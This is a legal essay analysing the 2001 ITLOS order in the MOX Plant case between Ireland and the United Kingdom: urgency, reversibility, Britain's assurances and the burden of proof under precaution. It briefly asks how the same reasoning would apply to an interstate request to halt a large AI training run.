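# The MOX Plant order of 2001, and whether it suits disputes over AI training runs

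## The plant, the two governments and the court

The MOX Plant case was a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel factory at Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England. In November 2001, a few weeks before the factory was due to start work, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, to stop it. In its order of 3 December, *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), ITLOS declined to stop the factory from opening but told the two governments to cooperate over its risks. Ireland wanted an activity on another state's territory halted before anyone had settled whether it was dangerous or unlawful, a problem that can also arise with activities other than making nuclear fuel.

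### Sellafield and its fuel

Sellafield covers about 480 acres of the Cumbrian coast and is 112 miles across the sea from Ireland at the nearest point. Ireland (2002) set out the site's history in its Memorial, the full written argument it filed after arbitration began. Britain began work there in 1947 on two reactors to make plutonium for weapons. In 1952 it started to extract the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, and the site has released radioactive waste into the Irish Sea and the air ever since. One of the reactors caught fire in October 1957, the first major accident in the history of nuclear power. From about 1971 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company wholly owned by the British state, ran the site and took in used fuel from British and foreign power stations.

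Most used, or spent, nuclear fuel is still usable. About 96 per cent of it is uranium, 1 per cent is plutonium that formed in the reactor, and 3 per cent is waste. An operator can store the fuel or reprocess it. BNFL reprocessed fuel at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which it opened at Sellafield in 1994. The plant cut the fuel into short lengths, dissolved them in hot nitric acid and drew off separate solutions of uranium, plutonium and waste. The waste solution is so radioactive that it would boil without constant cooling, and Sellafield kept it in 21 steel tanks until it could be turned into glass.

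Mixed oxide (MOX) fuel is a way of using the recovered plutonium. The manufacturer blends plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, so that plutonium typically makes up 3 to 10 per cent of the mixture, then presses the powder into pellets about a centimetre long and bakes them hard. The pellets go into metal rods, and bundles of rods go into a reactor. According to ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings*, Ireland's counsel Eoghan Fitzsimons showed the judges at the hearing a dummy pellet on screen beside a one-mark coin, and told them that the 0.4 grams of plutonium in a real pellet could kill 5,000 people if evenly distributed.

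BNFL built its new MOX plant between April 1994 and August 1995, at a cost of £470 million. The plant could make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, compared with about 8 at BNFL's existing pilot plant. No British reactor used MOX fuel, so all the output would be exported, and much of the plant's business depended on Japan. The plant then stood idle for six years, while the British authorities held five rounds of public consultation. In 1999 it emerged that staff at the pilot plant had falsified quality checks on fuel for Japan.

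The new plant's tie to THORP mattered because reprocessing puts far more radioactivity into the sea than mixing dry powders does. Nobody disputed that the plutonium for the MOX plant came from THORP. Ireland also argued that authorising the MOX plant would prolong THORP's operation. It said that THORP had won no new contracts since 1997 and would otherwise run out of work sometime between 2007 and 2010, but that customers who wanted MOX fuel might sign up for more reprocessing too. Ireland therefore argued that the discharges of both plants should be counted together.

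The United Kingdom (2003) denied this in its Counter-Memorial, the written reply. It argued that the authorisation covered only plutonium that THORP had already separated or would separate under existing contracts, that any new contract would need a minister's approval, and that THORP had years of work ahead with or without the MOX plant. It also pointed out that Ireland's own expert had argued in a separate arbitration that BNFL had little prospect of winning more reprocessing business. If that was right, the MOX plant could hardly lengthen THORP's life by much. Ireland's case on this point depended on a commercial forecast, which Ireland could not test because the British government would not release BNFL's figures.

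### What Ireland complained of

Irish ministers said openly that they wanted all of Sellafield shut, and British lawyers used those statements against Ireland. Ireland's legal claim had to be narrower. It concerned the authorisation of the MOX plant and the related shipments.

Ireland's oldest complaint was about the environmental statement that BNFL had prepared in October 1993 to support its planning application. Ireland objected in 1994 that the statement lacked detail, and from 1999 that it was out of date. By then both states had joined the law of the sea treaty on which Ireland now relied, and in 1998 the governments of the north-east Atlantic region, including Britain's, had pledged to reduce artificial radioactive substances in the sea to "close to zero" by 2020. BNFL had also not assessed the shipments, the effect on THORP's discharges or the risk of an attack.

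The United Kingdom replied that the treaty had bound it only from 24 August 1997, so a 1993 document could not have breached it. It also cited a February 1997 European Commission opinion, which found that the plant's normal operation would expose people in other member states to radiation doses negligible for health. That opinion is the closest thing in the record to an outside check on the British figures, but it relied on data Britain had supplied and, as Ireland objected, dealt with human health, not the sea.

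Ireland's evidence on the state of the Irish Sea was strong. The OSPAR Commission, which administers the regional treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, had estimated in 2000 that the sea's sediments held some 200 kilograms of plutonium. Tides enter the sea from both ends and flush it poorly, so pollutants tend to stay. But these figures describe pollution from older plants, and the same OSPAR assessment reported that most inputs had fallen drastically. They show very little about what a dry fuel factory would add. The United Kingdom told ITLOS that the risk of pollution from the factory was "infinitesimally small". Fitzsimons, for Ireland, told the judges that it made no difference whether the discharges would be large, medium or small, because Ireland claimed a right to no further radioactive pollution.

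The two governments also disagreed about shipping. Spent fuel would come in through the Irish Sea and MOX fuel would go out. At the hearing, Ireland estimated that returning Japan's plutonium as MOX would take at least 40 voyages. By July 2002, it had raised the figure to 60, based on a larger tonnage. Ireland made its own estimates because the British government would not disclose numbers or routes. Britain maintained that the plant would not increase sea transport.

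The attacks of 11 September 2001 came three weeks before the authorisation, and Ireland argued that Britain had neither assessed the risk of a similar attack on Sellafield nor drawn up a proper plan for responding to one. Fitzsimons cited a report commissioned for the European Parliament, which estimated that a release from a single tank of liquid waste could have about four times the consequences of the Chernobyl accident. The British Attorney General told the Tribunal that the report had been widely criticised as unscientific, and Britain maintained that it already had very extensive security precautions. The tanks were there with or without the MOX plant, so the argument applied to the new plant only in so far as it made the site a more tempting target.

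Ireland's best-documented complaint was about information. European law required the British government to show that the economic and social benefits of making MOX fuel justified any harm to health, and two firms of consultants had reviewed BNFL's business case for that purpose. The government published their reports but cut out economic figures, citing commercial confidentiality. In May 2000 Ireland asked for the missing material, and in October Britain refused. A year later, on 30 October 2001, Ireland asked when the plant would start. It learned the date from BNFL's lawyers, who had written in a separate case in London that the company meant to open its first can of plutonium on or around 23 November, and that reversing the start-up would become much more costly and complex after that. On 6 November Ireland learned that the date had slipped to 20 December.

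The United Kingdom could list many channels through which the two governments exchanged information, from embassies to a standing contact group on radioactivity, and Ireland had taken part in at least four of the five consultations. Still, a government that has to learn from a company's lawyers when a neighbouring country's nuclear plant will open has a grievance even if the plant is harmless. Ireland's legal team therefore claimed procedural rights, to a proper assessment and to Britain's cooperation, as well as a substantive right not to suffer further pollution. Britain could violate the procedural rights even if no radioactivity reached the Irish coast.

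### The treaty and its two tribunals

Both kinds of right came from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, or UNCLOS, which had been in force for Ireland since 1996. The treaty is best known for its rules on territorial waters and fishing zones, but it also obliges states to prevent pollution of the sea, to cooperate in protecting it, and to assess planned activities that may pollute it substantially. Unusually for such a broad treaty, it requires states to accept the settlement of disputes by a court or tribunal. Each state may choose among several procedures, and where two states have not accepted the same one, as Ireland and the United Kingdom had not, the dispute goes to arbitration under the treaty's seventh annex. An Annex VII tribunal is a panel of five arbitrators whom the parties appoint for that one case.

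Such a panel takes time to assemble. Ireland began its arbitration in October 2001, and the two governments did not report the panel complete until April 2002. BNFL could have the plant running long before then. Provisional measures exist for such situations. They are binding orders that a court makes to preserve the parties' positions until the case is decided.

Article 290 of UNCLOS governs provisional measures. Under its first paragraph, a court may order them either to preserve the parties' rights until the final decision or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. For the second purpose, a state need not show damage to any right of its own, so the article protects more than the litigants' rights.

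The fifth paragraph covers the period before the arbitrators are in place, which may last only a few months. A state that wants measures must first put its request to the other side. If the two cannot agree within two weeks on a court to hear it, the state may take the request to ITLOS. ITLOS can order measures if it finds that the future Annex VII tribunal would have jurisdiction *prima facie* (on a first look, without settling the point) and that "the urgency of the situation" requires them. ITLOS took the second condition to mean that action prejudicing a party's rights, or seriously harming the marine environment, was likely before the arbitrators could be appointed. ITLOS does not decide the dispute itself, and once the arbitrators are in place they may change, cancel or confirm whatever it has ordered.

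### From authorisation to order

On 3 October 2001 the British ministers for the environment and for health decided that the manufacture of MOX fuel was justified. Ireland called this decision the authorisation, although the nuclear safety regulator still had to approve the introduction of plutonium, which it did on 19 December. The ministers had excluded the £470 million already spent on construction from their calculation, and on that basis consultants expected the plant to earn around £200 million over its life. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace challenged that method in the English courts and lost.

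Ireland wrote on 16 October asking Britain to suspend the authorisation at once. Britain offered to discuss Ireland's concerns, but Ireland answered that talks were pointless unless Britain was willing to suspend the authorisation, which Britain declined to do. On 25 October Ireland started the arbitration and formally requested provisional measures. It took the request to ITLOS on 9 November. The court heard both sides on 19 and 20 November. Twenty of its permanent members sat with Alberto Székely, a Mexican lawyer whom Ireland had chosen because the bench included no Irish judge. The plant was due to be commissioned on or around 20 December.

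Ireland asked for four measures:

1. that the United Kingdom immediately suspend the authorisation of the plant, or prevent its operation by other means;
2. that it allow no radioactive material connected with the plant to move into or out of British waters;
3. that it do nothing to aggravate or extend the dispute, or make it harder to resolve;
4. that it do nothing to prejudice Ireland's rights in carrying out whatever the arbitrators might decide.

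Ireland offered to observe the last two itself. The United Kingdom asked the Tribunal to reject the whole request and order Ireland to pay the costs. It argued, among other things, that the dispute belonged before the courts and arbitrators set up under European treaties. The ITLOS judges disagreed. They held that a claim under UNCLOS goes to the procedures of UNCLOS even where another treaty contains the same duties, so they found the first condition of the fifth paragraph met.

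The Tribunal refused Ireland the suspension order, which would have stopped the plant until the arbitrators could rule, because it saw no urgent need for one in the short time before they took over. Instead, it unanimously made what can be called a cooperation order. The plant could open, but the two states had to consult at once, exchange information, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution as appropriate.

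### The same request about a training run

Companies build AI models through training runs, computations lasting weeks or months that produce a new model or extend the abilities of an existing one. The result is a set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. During the run the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume after a stop. Suppose that a company plans a very large training run in one country, the host state, and that another government, the requesting state, fears that the finished model could do serious damage beyond the host's borders. Suppose too that a treaty let the requesting state take its objection to a court or treaty body. It would probably ask, as Ireland did, for a halt until the dispute was decided, and the host state would probably reply, as Britain did, that the danger was negligible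 and the delay expensive. What should the court or treaty body order?

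## Why the Tribunal found no urgency to suspend the plant

Ireland met the first of the two conditions for provisional measures, because the future Annex VII tribunal appeared to have jurisdiction. It did not meet the second, urgency, largely because the judges assessed urgency over a period of about two months and almost everything Ireland feared was further off.

### Whether the arbitrators could hear the case

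Britain's main objection rested on article 282 of UNCLOS. Under that article, if two states have agreed in another treaty to send a dispute about UNCLOS to a procedure that ends in a binding decision, that procedure replaces the ones in UNCLOS. In its Written Response of 15 November, the United Kingdom (2001) argued that each of Ireland's complaints belonged in another forum. Arbitrators under the OSPAR Convention, the north-east Atlantic treaty, already had the complaint about the missing economic figures. Ireland had started that case in June 2001, and the panel was to hold its first meeting on 8 December. The complaints about the environmental statement and the economic case for MOX fuel depended on European directives, and the European treaties required member states to take disputes over those only to the European Court of Justice. Britain argued that involving another tribunal would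 duplicate proceedings and risk inconsistent rulings.

Ireland answered that its rights under the various treaties were cumulative and that neither of the other forums could hear the whole dispute. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided the point on the wording of article 282. The article concerns agreements for settling disputes about UNCLOS, whereas the OSPAR and European procedures settle disputes about the OSPAR and European treaties. Even if two treaties contain identical duties, each duty exists separately, and judges may read the same words differently because the treaties differ in context, purpose, later practice and drafting history. *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* adds that states may agree to take UNCLOS disputes to another court, but that they have to do so explicitly and nobody should presume such an agreement.

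That reading kept UNCLOS's own procedures available even when a regional treaty covered the same subject. It did not address Britain's worry about inconsistent rulings, since two panels might now both consider whether Britain should have released the same figures. The European Court of Justice later sided with Britain on the European part of the argument.

Britain also said that Ireland had sued too soon. Article 283 obliges states in a dispute to exchange views promptly on how to settle it. Britain said that Ireland's letters asking for the economic figures had not mentioned UNCLOS. At a meeting on 5 October 2001, an Irish lawyer had read out a statement announcing proceedings under UNCLOS and had refused to discuss it. Ireland had also insisted on suspension before any talks, which Britain considered a refusal to talk because the dispute was about the authorisation itself. Ireland had kept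 to this condition even when the British Prime Minister wrote to his Irish counterpart.

Ireland replied that it had raised the dispute under UNCLOS as early as July 1999. ITLOS held that a state need not keep exchanging views once it concludes that the possibilities of agreement are exhausted. This leaves much of the judgement to the state that wants to sue. Some of Britain's examples suggest that agreement was still possible on some points. Britain said, for instance, that the two sides could usefully have discussed the frequency of shipments in confidence. But neither government was going to give way on the central demand, and BNFL was about to open the plant.

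ITLOS needed only to find that the provisions Ireland relied on appeared to offer a basis for jurisdiction, which was a low threshold. Judge David Anderson, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, applied a test that Judge Lauterpacht had set out in 1957 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. It allows a court to act if some instrument appears to give it jurisdiction and contains no reservation "obviously excluding" it. Anderson doubted the majority's reasoning on both articles but still voted for the order. Because this first condition was so easy to meet, the outcome depended on urgency.

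### Sixty-five days

In paragraph 64 of its order, ITLOS closely followed the definition of urgency that the ICJ had used in 1991, when Finland tried to stop Denmark from building a bridge across the Great Belt strait. But the ICJ had asked whether action prejudicing a party's rights was likely before its own final decision, which can take years, while ITLOS asked whether such action was likely before the arbitrators were in place.

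Britain calculated that, under the treaty's timetable, the arbitration panel had to be complete within 104 days of Ireland's claim, by 6 February 2002, because the president of ITLOS could appoint any members on whom the parties failed to agree. Each government had already chosen one member. ITLOS made its order on 3 December, 65 days before that deadline and 17 days before BNFL planned to open its first can of plutonium.

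The United Kingdom argued that Ireland had to name a critical event within that period, show a real risk that the event would cause grave harm, and support the claim with evidence. The only event Ireland could name was the commissioning of the plant. BNFL planned to begin by moving a sealed can of plutonium into the building to calibrate the radiation monitors and test the shielding. On or around 20 December it would open a can and feed powder into the process, then raise the throughput in steps while it tested the product. No fuel would leave the plant before the summer. BNFL compared the dose that the most exposed people would receive from a full year's discharges to the dose an airline passenger receives in two seconds at cruising altitude. The United Kingdom expected the discharges during commissioning to be smaller still.

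Ireland's strongest arguments concerned events much later than February. By Ireland's own account, any extension of THORP's working life would begin in 2007 at the earliest. The dozens of voyages it feared would not begin until there was fuel to ship. THORP's existing discharges into the Irish Sea would continue during those two months whatever ITLOS decided about the new factory. In the verbatim record of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, argued that Ireland could not rely on harm from THORP to stop the new factory, because it had asked for no measures against THORP and had made no claim about it to the arbitrators.

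ITLOS decided on suspension in a single sentence, paragraph 81. It did not find that the urgency of the situation required the measures Ireland had requested "in the short period before the constitution of the Annex VII arbitral tribunal".

*Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah* distinguishes two tests in article 290. Under the first paragraph, a tribunal that has the whole case before it asks whether irreparable prejudice or serious harm might occur before a final decision. Under the fifth, ITLOS could ask only whether such damage might occur before the arbitrators took over. Ireland had written that irreparable prejudice was inevitable if the plant opened before a ruling on the merits, but Mensah replied that this was the wrong period. The judges could therefore have had evidence that harm might occur some years later and still have been right to refuse to suspend the plant.

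For the same reason, the refusal was not a finding that the plant was safe. Mensah wrote that it did not rule out damage while the dispute was pending, and meant only that Ireland had not produced enough evidence to justify using an exceptional power over a short period. He thought reasonable people could differ about the long-term risk, and ITLOS was right to leave the question to the arbitrators, who would probably have better information.

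Mensah added, however, that the judges had to act on damage they could reasonably foresee, even if its full effects would appear only after the arbitrators were in place. Ireland could therefore have won by showing that BNFL would do something irreversible before February, even if the harm to the Irish Sea came later.

### Whether Britain could undo the start-up

Ireland said that putting plutonium into the plant was exactly such an act. Its argument had four steps:

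1. BNFL would feed plutonium into the plant on or around 20 December.
2. Plutonium would contaminate the equipment, so that merely stopping the supply would not restore the earlier position. Cleaning the plant would be difficult and expensive, which made commissioning in practical terms a "near-irreversible step".
3. Once the plant was running, some radioactive material would reach the sea, with irreversible consequences, and the danger from leaks, accidents and attacks would be much greater.
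4. Ireland's rights would therefore suffer irrevocable violation before any tribunal could rule on them.

Nobody disputed the first step. On the second, Ireland had already softened its claim slightly. An Irish minister had written on 25 October of "irreversible steps", but in its request to ITLOS two weeks later Ireland wrote "near-irreversible". The United Kingdom said BNFL could halt commissioning at any point, then treat and store the contaminated materials until it could dispose of them. At worst, BNFL could decommission the plant. The United Kingdom accepted this would be costly and technically difficult, but said the industry knew the difficulties and could overcome them.

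Britain's more important reply was that BNFL would bear the cost of taking its own plant apart. Ireland would lose nothing by that, and a court does not protect an applicant because somebody else would have to pay if the applicant won. Ireland was asking whether the plant could be returned to its earlier condition, but the legal test for provisional measures concerns rights, so Britain asked whether a later judgment could restore Ireland's. Mensah's version of the test, taken from an old case between Belgium and China, is that prejudice is irreparable if payment, compensation or some other material restitution could not make it good.

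On that test Mensah sided with Britain. Both governments appeared to agree, he wrote, that neither the authorisation nor the commissioning was technically irreversible. If Ireland won, the arbitrators could order Britain to decommission the plant or to take the steps it should have taken before authorising it. Britain ran the greater risk by going ahead. Wolfrum could find only one consideration in favour of suspending the plant before the arbitrators took over, which was the risk Britain itself would run by opening on schedule, and he thought Britain was entitled to decide whether to run it.

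None of this answered Ireland's third step, because closing the plant would not remove plutonium already discharged into the sea. Britain replied that any discharges before the spring of 2002 were likely to be infinitesimal. Mensah went further and thought it unreasonable to believe that any pollution might occur in that period. The two positions are compatible because, as Wolfrum noted, UNCLOS defines pollution by its likely harmful effects, so a trace too small to do harm does not count. The two governments disagreed about whether the evidence showed that the traces from this plant were that small, and the answer depended partly on which of them had the burden of proof.

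### The promise about ships

Ireland's second request, for a ban on shipments connected with the plant, raised fewer difficulties because the United Kingdom promised no such shipments in the relevant period. It had written on 15 November that the plutonium for the first months was at Sellafield and that no MOX fuel would leave before the summer of 2002. These assurances did not cover the ships that brought spent fuel to THORP, some of which were due within the next three months under contracts many years old.

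At the hearing on 20 November Britain went further and gave three assurances, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea quoted in its order. Commissioning the plant would lead to no additional sea transport of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. There would be no export of MOX fuel until summer 2002, and no import to THORP in that period of spent fuel under contracts for conversion at the MOX plant. Britain then clarified that "summer" should read "October". The Tribunal placed these assurances on record in paragraph 80.

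Britain's promise ran for about ten months from the date of the order, while ITLOS was considering only the period before the arbitrators were in place, which was supposed to be about two months. The promise gave Ireland much of what it had requested on shipping, and Britain appeared to give up little, since BNFL had no fuel to export yet. It did not cover THORP's older contracts. It also meant the judges did not have to decide whether to restrict foreign ships. Anderson pointed out that Ireland's request was wide enough to require Britain to stop foreign ships carrying such cargo through its waters, although UNCLOS gives other states rights of passage there. A court could hardly have ordered that in a case between Britain and Ireland without considering those states.

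Seven of the 21 judges relied openly on what Britain had said. *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus*, a short text published with the order, describes an almost total lack of agreement between the governments about the science. In such uncertainty, the judges wrote, one might have expected ITLOS to preserve the existing situation, as it had done two years earlier in a dispute over fishing for southern bluefin tuna. They supported the refusal because Britain had given an assurance that there would be no shipments in the relevant period, and had stated that commissioning the plant and introducing plutonium were not irreversible. They considered it more important that the two governments were barely cooperating, and so they thought an order to cooperate was the most effective measure available.

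Britain controlled whether ships sailed under the new plant's contracts, and anyone could see if it broke its promises about them, but its statement about reversibility was an engineering judgement from the party that wanted to open the plant. Paragraph 80 covered only the promises about ships. ITLOS recorded no British undertaking to close or dismantle the plant if the arbitrators found against Britain, or to keep the process in a condition that would make dismantling easier. Britain would have had to obey an award anyway, which may be why nobody thought an undertaking necessary. Still, the judges who relied on the statement about reversibility had no independent check on it beyond Ireland's admission that the step was only "near" irreversible.

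### Money in a working plant

The argument that Britain opened the plant at its own risk assumes that, if Ireland won, the arbitrators would be about as ready to close a working plant as to keep an idle one from opening. They would certainly have the power to close it, but the facts of the case give reasons to doubt that they would be as likely to do so.

One reason is that ministers had justified the plant without counting the cost of building it. This is a sensible way to make a decision about the future, and it makes an existing plant much easier to justify than one that has not been built. Commissioning would further strengthen the case for keeping the plant, because anyone proposing closure afterwards would have to count the cost of decontaminating it, the contracts BNFL would break and the loss of up to 480 jobs in a part of England with high unemployment.

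Britain's own evidence about delay supports the same conclusion. According to the United Kingdom, BNFL's first customer had reserved capacity with a competitor and would soon decide whether to use it. If it did, BNFL would lose more than £10 million. Losing the second customer's order would cost at least as much again and put later orders worth several tens of millions at risk. A third customer was watching the plant's progress while negotiating for enough fuel to occupy it for three or four years. Keeping staff and services on standby would cost about £385,000 a week, or some £2.6 million between 20 December and 6 February. These estimates came from a company with reason to make delay look expensive. But if a few weeks' delay could drive BNFL's customers away, a plant that had kept them for a year or more would be far harder to close than one standing idle in December.

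The same figures also count against Ireland. Besides preserving the existing position, a suspension order might have lost BNFL the contracts that made the plant worth opening, before any tribunal had found anything wrong with the plant. Ireland had not offered to cover that loss if its claim failed. Arbitrators would also have good reason to ignore money that BNFL spent while Ireland's claim was pending, because counting it would reward any government that hurried.

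On balance, the own-risk argument is right that the government should pay for its own wrong decision, but closure would still be less likely once the plant had opened. Mensah named two remedies, decommissioning the plant and returning to the missed procedures, and the arbitrators would find the second, milder one much easier to choose once the plant was operating. His own definition of irreparable prejudice includes damage after which nobody could restore the injured party "materially" to its earlier situation, which suggests that the practical prospects of a remedy matter as well as the arbitrators' formal power to order it.

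### A slow risk and a short period

A court in ITLOS's position has good reasons to look only a short way ahead. Its power only fills the gap until the arbitrators take over. They can order their own measures with the final decision in view, so an applicant who fails on timing can try again before them. ITLOS decided Ireland's request in 24 days, which was too little time to settle a dispute about the effects of radioactivity over decades.

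Some risks build up slowly, and a plant that will discharge small amounts for decades will almost never do serious harm in any given two months. If every body looked only two months ahead, none would ever find urgency. UNCLOS avoids that result because the arbitrators look further ahead. A gap remains when one body takes over from the other, because ITLOS measured urgency up to the day the panel was constituted, but a new panel still needs time to receive a request, hear both sides and decide. The panel was also late, and the two governments reported it complete only in April instead of by 6 February. If BNFL kept to its timetable, the plant would by then have contained plutonium for more than three months, and Ireland would have been asking the arbitrators to stop a working plant instead of delaying its opening.

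If the discharges were as small as Britain estimated, those extra months made little difference to Ireland. They could matter a great deal for an activity whose main danger comes at the start or soon after. Mensah's qualification helps there, because judges who can foresee damage may act before it occurs, but they need evidence of it.

Several judges wanted a fuller explanation than paragraph 81 gave. Mensah thought ITLOS should have said explicitly that it expected no pollution before the spring. Wolfrum would have preferred it to say that it had no mandate to protect Ireland's substantive right not to be polluted. Protecting that right would have required at least a summary assessment of the radioactivity already in the Irish Sea and of what the plant would add, which he regarded as matters for the arbitrators. Alberto Székely, the judge Ireland had chosen, by contrast wrote in his opinion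 that he could not agree with paragraph 81, though he voted for the cooperation order (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2001).

Anderson wanted to go furthest against Ireland. He would have supported an outright finding that Ireland had not shown that irreparable prejudice to its rights, or serious harm to the sea, would occur before the arbitrators took over. He pointed to the small scale of the discharges, the distance of more than 100 miles to Ireland and the short time involved. On Ireland's complaint about assessment, he relied on the British environmental statement and the European Commission's favourable opinion, which followed a review by independent experts. He would have ordered no measures and only encouraged the governments to talk, as the ICJ had done in the Great Belt case.

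Anderson's finding looks right for a period of two months, on the evidence ITLOS had. But to make it, the judges would have had to weigh technical documents that Wolfrum thought they should not evaluate at that stage. Britain could also have cited the finding against Ireland at the next hearing, even though it covered only a few weeks. Because the Tribunal did not make that finding, Ireland could ask the arbitrators for the same suspension over a longer period without a ruling against it on the danger of the plant.

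## Who had to prove what when the science was disputed

ITLOS refused to suspend the plant because of the short time involved, so it did not have to decide whether the discharges were dangerous. The two governments had argued at length about that, and about which of them had to prove its case if the science was uncertain. ITLOS answered neither question, but three judges discussed them in separate opinions and disagreed.

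### Two sets of figures

The figures in Ireland's Request to ITLOS (Ireland, 2001) covered all of Sellafield's discharges into the sea since the 1950s. They came from the report for the European Parliament whose scientific standing Britain disputed. The report estimated that the site had discharged over 40,000 terabecquerels of caesium-137, 113,000 of beta emitters and 1,600 of alpha emitters, the group that includes most plutonium. It also estimated that the seabed held 250 to 500 kilograms of plutonium, more than the OSPAR Commission's estimate of roughly 200 a year earlier.

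A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels. The unit measures how much radioactivity a plant releases but not the harm it does. Half of any quantity of caesium-137 decays in about 30 years, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000, and some kinds of radiation do far more damage inside the body than others. Scientists therefore also calculate doses. The gray, equal to one joule per kilogram, measures the energy that radiation deposits in the tissue of people or other animals. The sievert adjusts that figure for the harm to humans, and counts alpha radiation 20 times as heavily as the same energy from gamma rays.

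Britain based its argument on the radiation doses expected from the new plant alone. According to the hearing record published by ITLOS, Lord Goldsmith showed the judges a finding by the Environment Agency, which regulates discharges in England. It put the dose from the MOX plant's gas and liquid discharges at "less than one millionth" of the dose from natural background radiation. Natural background gives the average person somewhat over two millisieverts a year, so a millionth of it is two or three billionths of a sievert. BNFL's comparison with two seconds in an airliner comes to about the same dose. Both figures were forecasts, because the plant had never handled plutonium.

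Ireland had little evidence against this. BNFL's 1993 environmental statement forecast about 120 cubic metres a year of solid waste contaminated with plutonium. It also forecast about 107 cubic metres of water from washing floors and fuel assemblies, which would go through THORP to the site's treatment facilities and then to the sea. It did not give the water's radioactivity or name the isotopes. According to the minutes published by ITLOS, Michael McDowell, the Irish Attorney General, told the judges that the plant would certainly add to the contamination, but that his government did not know by how much or with what substances because Britain would not share the details. Ireland's own Request cites the October 1998 Environment Agency document that contains the finding about a millionth, though on a different point. So Ireland had the regulator's conclusion about the dose, but it complained,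 with reason, that it lacked the data to check it.

The two sets of published figures hardly conflict, although the seven judges' joint declaration describes scientific disagreement. The governments disagreed mainly about what to count. Ireland counted the whole site, and Britain counted the new plant. Ireland worried about the sea, where lobsters and seaweeds concentrate radioactive isotopes, while the Environment Agency's figure was a comparison of doses. Ireland also held that any new discharge, however small, violated its rights.

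Later pleadings confirm that the amount of radioactivity was not the main issue. In its April 2003 Rejoinder in the arbitration, the United Kingdom (2003) wrote that both sides now appeared to accept that doses from the MOX plant were of negligible radiological significance. It also quoted Ireland as accepting that its case did not depend on "proven and serious detrimental effects" on the life of the Irish Sea. This is Britain's account of its opponent's position, and the ITLOS judges did not have it in 2001. But it fits Ireland's argument by 2003 that Britain could not rely on doses within international safety limits, or on an absence of evidence of harm to other species. That argument succeeds only if Britain has to prove that the plant is safe.

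### What Ireland wanted precaution to do

The burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A state that asks for a provisional measure normally bears that burden, and the United Kingdom relied on this rule. It argued that Ireland had supplied no proof of irreparable damage to its rights or of serious harm to the sea, and that the precautionary principle did not apply on the facts (ITLOS order, para. 75). Ireland argued that the principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise (para. 71).

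Ireland described the precautionary principle as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty containing it. It cited a series of declarations that states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action", beginning with one by the North Sea ministers in 1984. The best known is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which more than 175 states adopted. It provides that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

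Principle 15 removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not tell a court who has to show that a serious threat exists, which was what the two governments disagreed about. Ireland had a better text in Agenda 21, the action plan from the same conference. It asks states not to allow the storage or disposal of radioactive waste near the sea unless they determine that the scientific evidence shows no unacceptable risk, which puts the task of showing this on the state that wants to go ahead. But Agenda 21 is not binding, the passage is about waste and not fuel factories, and "no unacceptable risk" is a much easier standard to meet than no harm.

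Ireland wanted a stricter standard than either text contains. It asked the arbitrators to keep the plant closed until someone had shown that it would deliberately discharge no radioactive material into the Irish Sea. BNFL had already forecast radioactive effluent, so no evidence could have met that standard, and the burden of proof would have amounted to a ban. Ireland based the standard on the ministers' "close to zero" pledge of 1998, which it read as a presumption against any new source. But the ministers had promised to reduce the total by a certain date, and had listed technical feasibility and legitimate uses of the sea as considerations, so a very small new source would not obviously have broken the pledge.

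Ireland asked for much less on urgency, the point ITLOS had to decide. It submitted only that precaution "might usefully inform" the judges' assessment. Ireland did not specify how in its Request, for example by arguing that a small chance of grave harm before February should be enough. ITLOS set out both sides' arguments but ruled on urgency without adopting either. The order therefore does not establish whether precaution shifts the burden of proof in a request for provisional measures.

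### Wolfrum's case against using it

Wolfrum doubted that precaution had become customary law, though he noted that the OSPAR Convention contains it. He also thought that states agreed on only one consequence of it, a reversed burden of proof, under which a state that wants to carry on an activity has to prove that it will not result in any harm. Even if that was the law, he wrote, Ireland could not use it to obtain provisional measures. His argument has three premises:

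1. To protect the sea by a provisional measure, ITLOS would first have had to make the summary assessment of the sea and the plant that he thought belonged to the arbitrators. A provisional measure must not anticipate their judgment.
2. If precaution allowed ITLOS to skip that assessment, any applicant who argued with some plausibility that its rights or the sea were at risk would obtain a measure automatically.
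3. Provisional measures have to take account of the rights of all the parties, so they cannot be automatic.

A court that applies precaution at this stage must therefore either weigh the evidence and so prejudge the case, or decide without weighing it and grant every plausible applicant's request.

The premise about anticipating the merits is the weakest. Article 290 lets ITLOS act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and a court cannot tell whether such harm is likely without looking at the evidence. A preliminary view of that evidence does not bind the arbitrators, just as the preliminary finding on jurisdiction did not. Refusing a measure also involves a view of the evidence. Mensah could hardly have dismissed the idea of pollution before the spring without considering what the plant would discharge. Wolfrum's point has practical force, because ITLOS had little time, no experts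 of its own and two governments that disagreed about most of the documents. But these limits are a reason for a court to be modest in its findings, and they don't justify a rule against making any.

The warning about automatic measures is much stronger, at least against the case that Ireland pleaded. If the host state has to prove that there will be no harm, it will practically always fail, since nobody can prove that about a factory. A milder version of precaution would avoid this result. It might require the host state to respond only after the applicant had produced credible evidence of serious harm within the relevant period. A host state with a sound assessment by an independent body could answer that evidence and win. Wolfrum did not consider such a version, perhaps because Ireland had not offered one.

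Wolfrum's third premise, that judges should balance both parties' rights, is reasonable, but his first premise makes the balancing impossible. Britain had a real interest in opening a lawful plant on time, and BNFL had contracts. On the other side, McDowell had told the judges that Ireland would carry the risk of an activity from which it derived no benefit. A court cannot balance a delay against a risk without some idea of how large the risk is, and the first premise bars judges from looking at the evidence they would need to form one. In practice the activity then goes ahead, and the state that objects bears the uncertainty.

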